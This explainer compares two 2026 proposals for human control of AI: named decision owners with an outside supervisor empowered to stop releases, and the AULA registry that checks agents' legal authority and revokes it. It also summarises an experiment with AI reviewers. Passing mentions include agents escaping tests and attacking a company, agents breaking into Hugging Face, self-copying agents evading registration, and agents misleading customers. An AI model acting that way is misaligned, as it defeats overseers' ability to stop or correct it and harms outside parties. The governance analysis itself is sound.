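In the OpenAI incident, warning signs reached employees who had no clear rule for stopping the tests. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would settle in advance who can stop an AI system and who answers for letting it run. Under one, AI developers would name the people who make their most important decisions and let an outsider halt some of those decisions. The other would register AI agents to people or companies and check each agent's legal authority before it acts. Nobody has tested either proposal in practice.

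### What counts as control

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. By their definition, control exists only if particular people and institutions can notice a serious problem, object to the decision, and block or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to do so. A working kill switch therefore provides control only if somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

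They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses the most advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it includes a named person, the date the arrangement took or will take effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never used or tested its stop may say so instead. The answer "Our safety committee reviews every release" would fail on every point. An organisation would pass if it answered that a named director has been able to block releases since March 1, that she changed 6 of 40 decisions after challenges and blocked none, and that outsiders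 watched a test of the block in May.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. Frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is alert or that the earlier work was poor.

### A decision record, a supervisor and two clocks

Before acting on an important decision, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Afterwards it would add what happened. The record would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. The public would see a summary naming the decision owner and anyone who overrode a warning. Only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that junior employees could object safely.

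The record would include a register of AI agents, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, who would describe its purpose in one line. Its permissions would cover only that purpose, and it would stop on its expiry date unless somebody renewed it. The system that monitors the agent would write the agent's log. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They advise treating the figures as rough.

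The proposed supervisor would be a team inside each leading developer, with the same access as an employee. Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators such access, but bank supervisors also have independent funding and the power to act. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside an isolated environment. The holder of this power would not report to the chief executive.

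This list might not have covered the OpenAI tests, because nobody there decided to let the agents out. The list would be stronger if it also included continuing a test after a serious alert.

Developers would also publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 100 days and one team needs 140 days to review each. The team would finish reviewing the first model 140 days after the developer completed it, but would finish reviewing the fifth 300 days after its completion.

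A long review does not by itself show that people have lost control, because a second team would clear this queue. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about "review debt", the unresolved findings that a developer carries into its next model. They would therefore have each developer publish a rule for what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

### Publication, then contract, then law

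A developer can publish its records, its two times and a list of who holds which power without waiting for its competitors. This would reveal how it makes decisions, but not how its models work. Giving an outsider the power to stop the developer would require a contract. Binding pauses would begin only once a set number of developers had signed, since a developer that paused alone would fall behind. A signatory facing an expensive stop could still withdraw or move the work abroad, so legislation would have to follow.

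Bank supervision developed in a similar order. When the country had no central bank, the New York clearing house inspected its members and suspended or expelled those that failed. Supervision under statute later replaced this arrangement.

The plan relies on several institutions because none of them controls the whole industry. Investors can vote their shares, hospitals and banks can refuse to buy, and legislatures can attach the three questions to military budgets. A body of five to seven people would publish judgements of the answers but would have no power to stop anything. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its funds, and the body would dissolve if no developer or fund took part within two years.

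All this depends on customers and investors caring about the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that otherwise the first developer to take part would bear the cost and gain nothing. Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Registering agents to people and companies

An access key shows that an AI agent may connect to a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or what that person authorised. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to provide this information. An independent registry would link each agent to an identified legal person, which can be a human or a company.

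Anyone could look up an agent to check that it was registered and that nobody had revoked its authority, but the public entry would not name the person responsible for it. A business dealing with the agent would learn the name from its credentials, while someone the agent had harmed might have to ask the registrar, who would disclose it as local law allowed. Rosenbacke and colleagues, by contrast, would publish the names of decision owners.

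An "Agent Workforce Mandate" would set out the agent's permissions, in effect serving as an action envelope with legal force. The mandate pairs ordinary legal language with clauses that software can evaluate. Before each act with legal consequences, a program called the legal interlock would check the mandate and any contract with the other party. The interlock could allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the "control plane", the system that holds the agent's current legal status.

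Other registers would do less to control an agent while it is running. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but Blycha and colleagues point out that it does not tie a system's behaviour to its entry. They also describe law professor Kevin Werbach's proposal for tiered registration, whose highest tier would require a bond. The bond could help pay for harm but would not block the harmful act.

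### One payment from start to finish

The paper's example is a cross-border payment between two banks. Suppose the mandate lets Bank A's agent pay up to $1 million, and a client asks the agent to send $800,000 to a supplier at Bank B.

1. The control plane sends the client's instruction to the agent's interlock, along with the agent's current authority.
2. The interlock confirms that this is the registered agent. It then checks the payment against the mandate, the client's instruction and the contract between the banks.
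3. The payment passes, so the agent sends it and presents proof of its authority. Bank B's own interlock checks the proof and applies the same contract.
4. Each interlock records its result and the version of the rules it used, and the system compares the two records afterwards.
5. If the client withdraws the instruction, the control plane ends the agent's authority to pay.

If the payment were $1.2 million, the interlock would have to consult the control plane before releasing it, and the mandate could require a person's approval. But if the client had meant to send $80,000 and typed an extra zero, the $800,000 payment would pass every check.

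The system normally compares the banks' records after the payment, so it might detect a disagreement between them too late. For the most serious acts, a contract can require both interlocks to approve first. This is slower, and a failure at one bank could then block the other.

### Judgement written in advance

Blycha and colleagues compare the person who approves a mandate to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The investor decides before the trades happen but can fairly be held responsible for any that fall within those settings. In the same way, a few hours spent drafting a mandate could govern millions of acts.

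Software can easily enforce a spending limit, but not a duty to act in good faith. AULA would leave such duties in ordinary language and let a designated person or AI model judge whether an act meets them. The parties could also add a precise rule. In one example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and also call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, buying none if nobody answers. Software can check that the agent makes the calls, but an agent could make all five and still behave badly.

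Rules also leave things out. The paper uses legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that runs a profitable online business through dubious practices. The agent could mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved companies.

When the rules cannot settle a case, the interlock sends a request to a responsible person, who may be too tired or overworked to read it properly. AULA has several protections against this. The agent cannot create, suppress or avoid these requests, and an approval covers only the exact act described. The system records who approved each act, and if there are too many requests, it can narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. These protections do not ensure that the approver thinks carefully, and Blycha and colleagues accept that the quality of the person's judgement is outside their design.

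The workload depends on how many requests the rules can settle. Suppose a company's agents perform a million acts a day and the rules settle 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 requests, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, or a day's work for 11 people. The rules would have to settle 99.99% to reduce that to roughly one person's work. A company could achieve this by writing better rules or simply by allowing more acts.

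The paper predicts that a learning program could eventually apply the responsible person's past refusals to new cases. The program could deny an act, escalate it or narrow the agent's authority, but it could not allow anything the rules prohibit.

### Revoking an agent's authority

Revocation in AULA is both a legal and a technical act. When the responsible person withdraws an agent's authority, the control plane signals the agent's interlock to block further acts. It also invalidates the credentials of every agent working under that one, and other companies' interlocks stop accepting them. None of this requires the agent's cooperation. The system records when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent stopped, so the company can measure the delay.

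This gap matters in law because, at common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised may be bound by the agent's deals with someone who does not know that the authority has ended. Notifying the other party quickly reduces that risk.

A revocation can take time to reach a system that is offline, so credentials expire. Their lifetime limits how long another company might keep accepting a revoked one. If an agent makes 100 payments a minute, its credentials last 10 minutes, and the revocation reaches neither the agent nor the recipient, the agent could make 1,000 more payments. One-minute credentials would reduce this to 100, but a brief network failure would then also stop agents whose authority had not been revoked.

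### Human pace and machine pace

Rosenbacke and colleagues would slow important choices to a pace at which people can examine them, while AULA would have people choose the rules beforehand and software apply them at machine speed. A developer could use both by giving a supervisor the power to block a model's release and using mandates to govern what its agents do afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat as irreversible the decision to run a system too fast for human intervention, and would require two people to approve it beforehand.

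**Capture of the supervisor.** A common fund and fixed terms of office would make a supervisor more independent. But the supervisor would still need developers' help to understand their systems, and many qualified people have worked for a developer or hope to. Even an independent supervisor may hesitate to act. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act. Törnberg (2026) adds in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that appeals can repeat the original decision-maker's biases unless they are truly independent.

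AULA leaves fewer decisions to a supervisor, but someone still has to run the registry and the control planes. The company Nooriam developed AULA's two shared protocols and currently maintains them. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI companies should not own the legal infrastructure that governs them, and suggest that an independent standards body could take over the protocols. They leave open how to deal with a dishonest control-plane operator, or with two companies that submit matching false records.

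**Risk of scapegoating.** Publishing a decision owner's name could turn that person into a moral crumple zone. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the person on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, not on how the decision turned out. They cite surgeons who kept their death rates down by refusing very sick patients, and they expect people under too much personal pressure to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Naming someone also doesn't make them better informed, as Knight Capital's certificate showed.

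AULA can register an agent to a company without naming an employee, but it records who approved each escalated request. An employee who decided 100 of these requests in a day could be blamed for mistakes caused by a dangerous workload. A fair record would also show how many requests the employee received and who set that number.

A developer could draft the rules badly, for example by setting the thresholds for a stop so high that the supervisor never has a chance to act, or by defining a completed review too narrowly. AULA's software would apply the mistake to every act, whereas a human reviewer might notice it. Blycha and colleagues warn that poorly drafted rules can do more harm than they prevent. Developers could reduce this risk by testing each rule on deliberately bad requests before using it.

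**Agents outside the registry.** Neither proposal can make everyone take part. A developer can refuse to sign the contract, and once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without a supervisor. AULA would rely on banks and other businesses to refuse unregistered agents. That could work well against agents that need a business's consent to open an account or buy something, but it would do little against intruders like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

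Törnberg would hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for agents because agents can be copied or replaced. AULA would require each copy to be registered before it acts. But an agent that copied itself onto a computer outside the system would escape this rule until it tried to deal with a participating business.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose short emergency stops that only the independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They accept that setting the threshold for a stop too low would interrupt safe work, while setting it too high would miss real dangers. Their expiry dates could also interrupt safe work. For example, a hospital could run short of medicine if nobody renewed its ordering agent.

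A mistaken revocation in AULA could spread further, because it would reach every agent below the one revoked. Where stopping an agent completely would be costly, the contract can instead provide for narrower authority or give a company time to fix the problem. It can also set who pays for the loss. But a wrongful restriction might cause a company to break a contract, and an outsider harmed by the stop would have to rely on ordinary law.

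The evidence for both proposals is still limited. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare AULA with existing controls but have not reported results. In a study they cite, a layer of fixed rules around four AI models improved every model across about 12,600 answers, but those models gave advice to the public sector and did not act on anyone's behalf.

### Should a reviewer have to prove a violation?

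A supervisor with a broad veto can correct more errors but can also spoil more good decisions. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured this trade-off in an experiment with AI reviewers. Each of the 96 main tasks offered seven policies. Among the policies that stayed within a limit protecting one of seven simulated people, the right choice was the one that came closest overall to what all seven wanted. A second set of 96 tasks involved public projects with budgets and minimum levels of coverage.

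Ali gave the reviewer three kinds of proposal for every task: the best choice, one that broke the protective limit or another binding requirement, and one that was acceptable but not the best. He then applied the same review under two rules. Under broad authority, any readable recommendation replaced the proposal. Under the "evidence gate", a replacement took effect only if software confirmed the reviewer's evidence that the proposal broke a binding requirement and the replacement did not.

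The reviewers were two freely downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The table gives the results of broad authority as counts, calculated from Ali's percentages where he did not report the counts himself.

| Tasks and reviewer | Best choices made worse | Acceptable choices improved to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
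| Projects, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

The gate prevented all of these changes, good and bad, because none of the proposals broke a requirement. Its design guaranteed this, so the useful finding is how often each kind of change occurred. When proposals did break a requirement, the gate lost only two of the best corrections, both Qwen's and both on the project tasks.

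Which rule is better therefore depends on the proposals. Let *p* be the share of acceptable proposals that are already the best choice. For Qwen on the project tasks, the gate produces more best choices if

*p* × 57 > (1 − *p*) × 49,

which means that *p* must be above about 46%. For Mistral the figure is 68%. On the policy tasks it is only 2% for Qwen and 7% for Mistral, because broad review did so much damage there.

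Ali also ran 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 of the best proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best proposals with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated. Giving reviewers these options therefore does not ensure that they will use them sensibly.

The artificial setting limits how far these results apply. The reviewers were small AI models, not people or the most advanced systems, and in tests where a model wrote the proposals, the same model reviewed them. Every task had seven options and a known right answer, so software could verify a violation at once. Real supervisors disagree about facts and goals and need time to collect evidence. A gate would also enforce a badly written requirement. Ali suggests letting reviewers act alone on violations they can prove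 and sending other disagreements to a person or another vote, but did not test this.

The experiment also does not show when a supervisor should be able to stop an AI system, because its reviewers replaced one decision with another and never paused the system. On June 27, OpenAI's staff could not have proved that their agents would attack another company two weeks later, so a strict demand for proof could have ruled out the pause that was needed. It makes more sense to require proof before a reviewer replaces a decision or permanently revokes an agent's authority, but to allow a short pause on suspicion if the system has a safe state.
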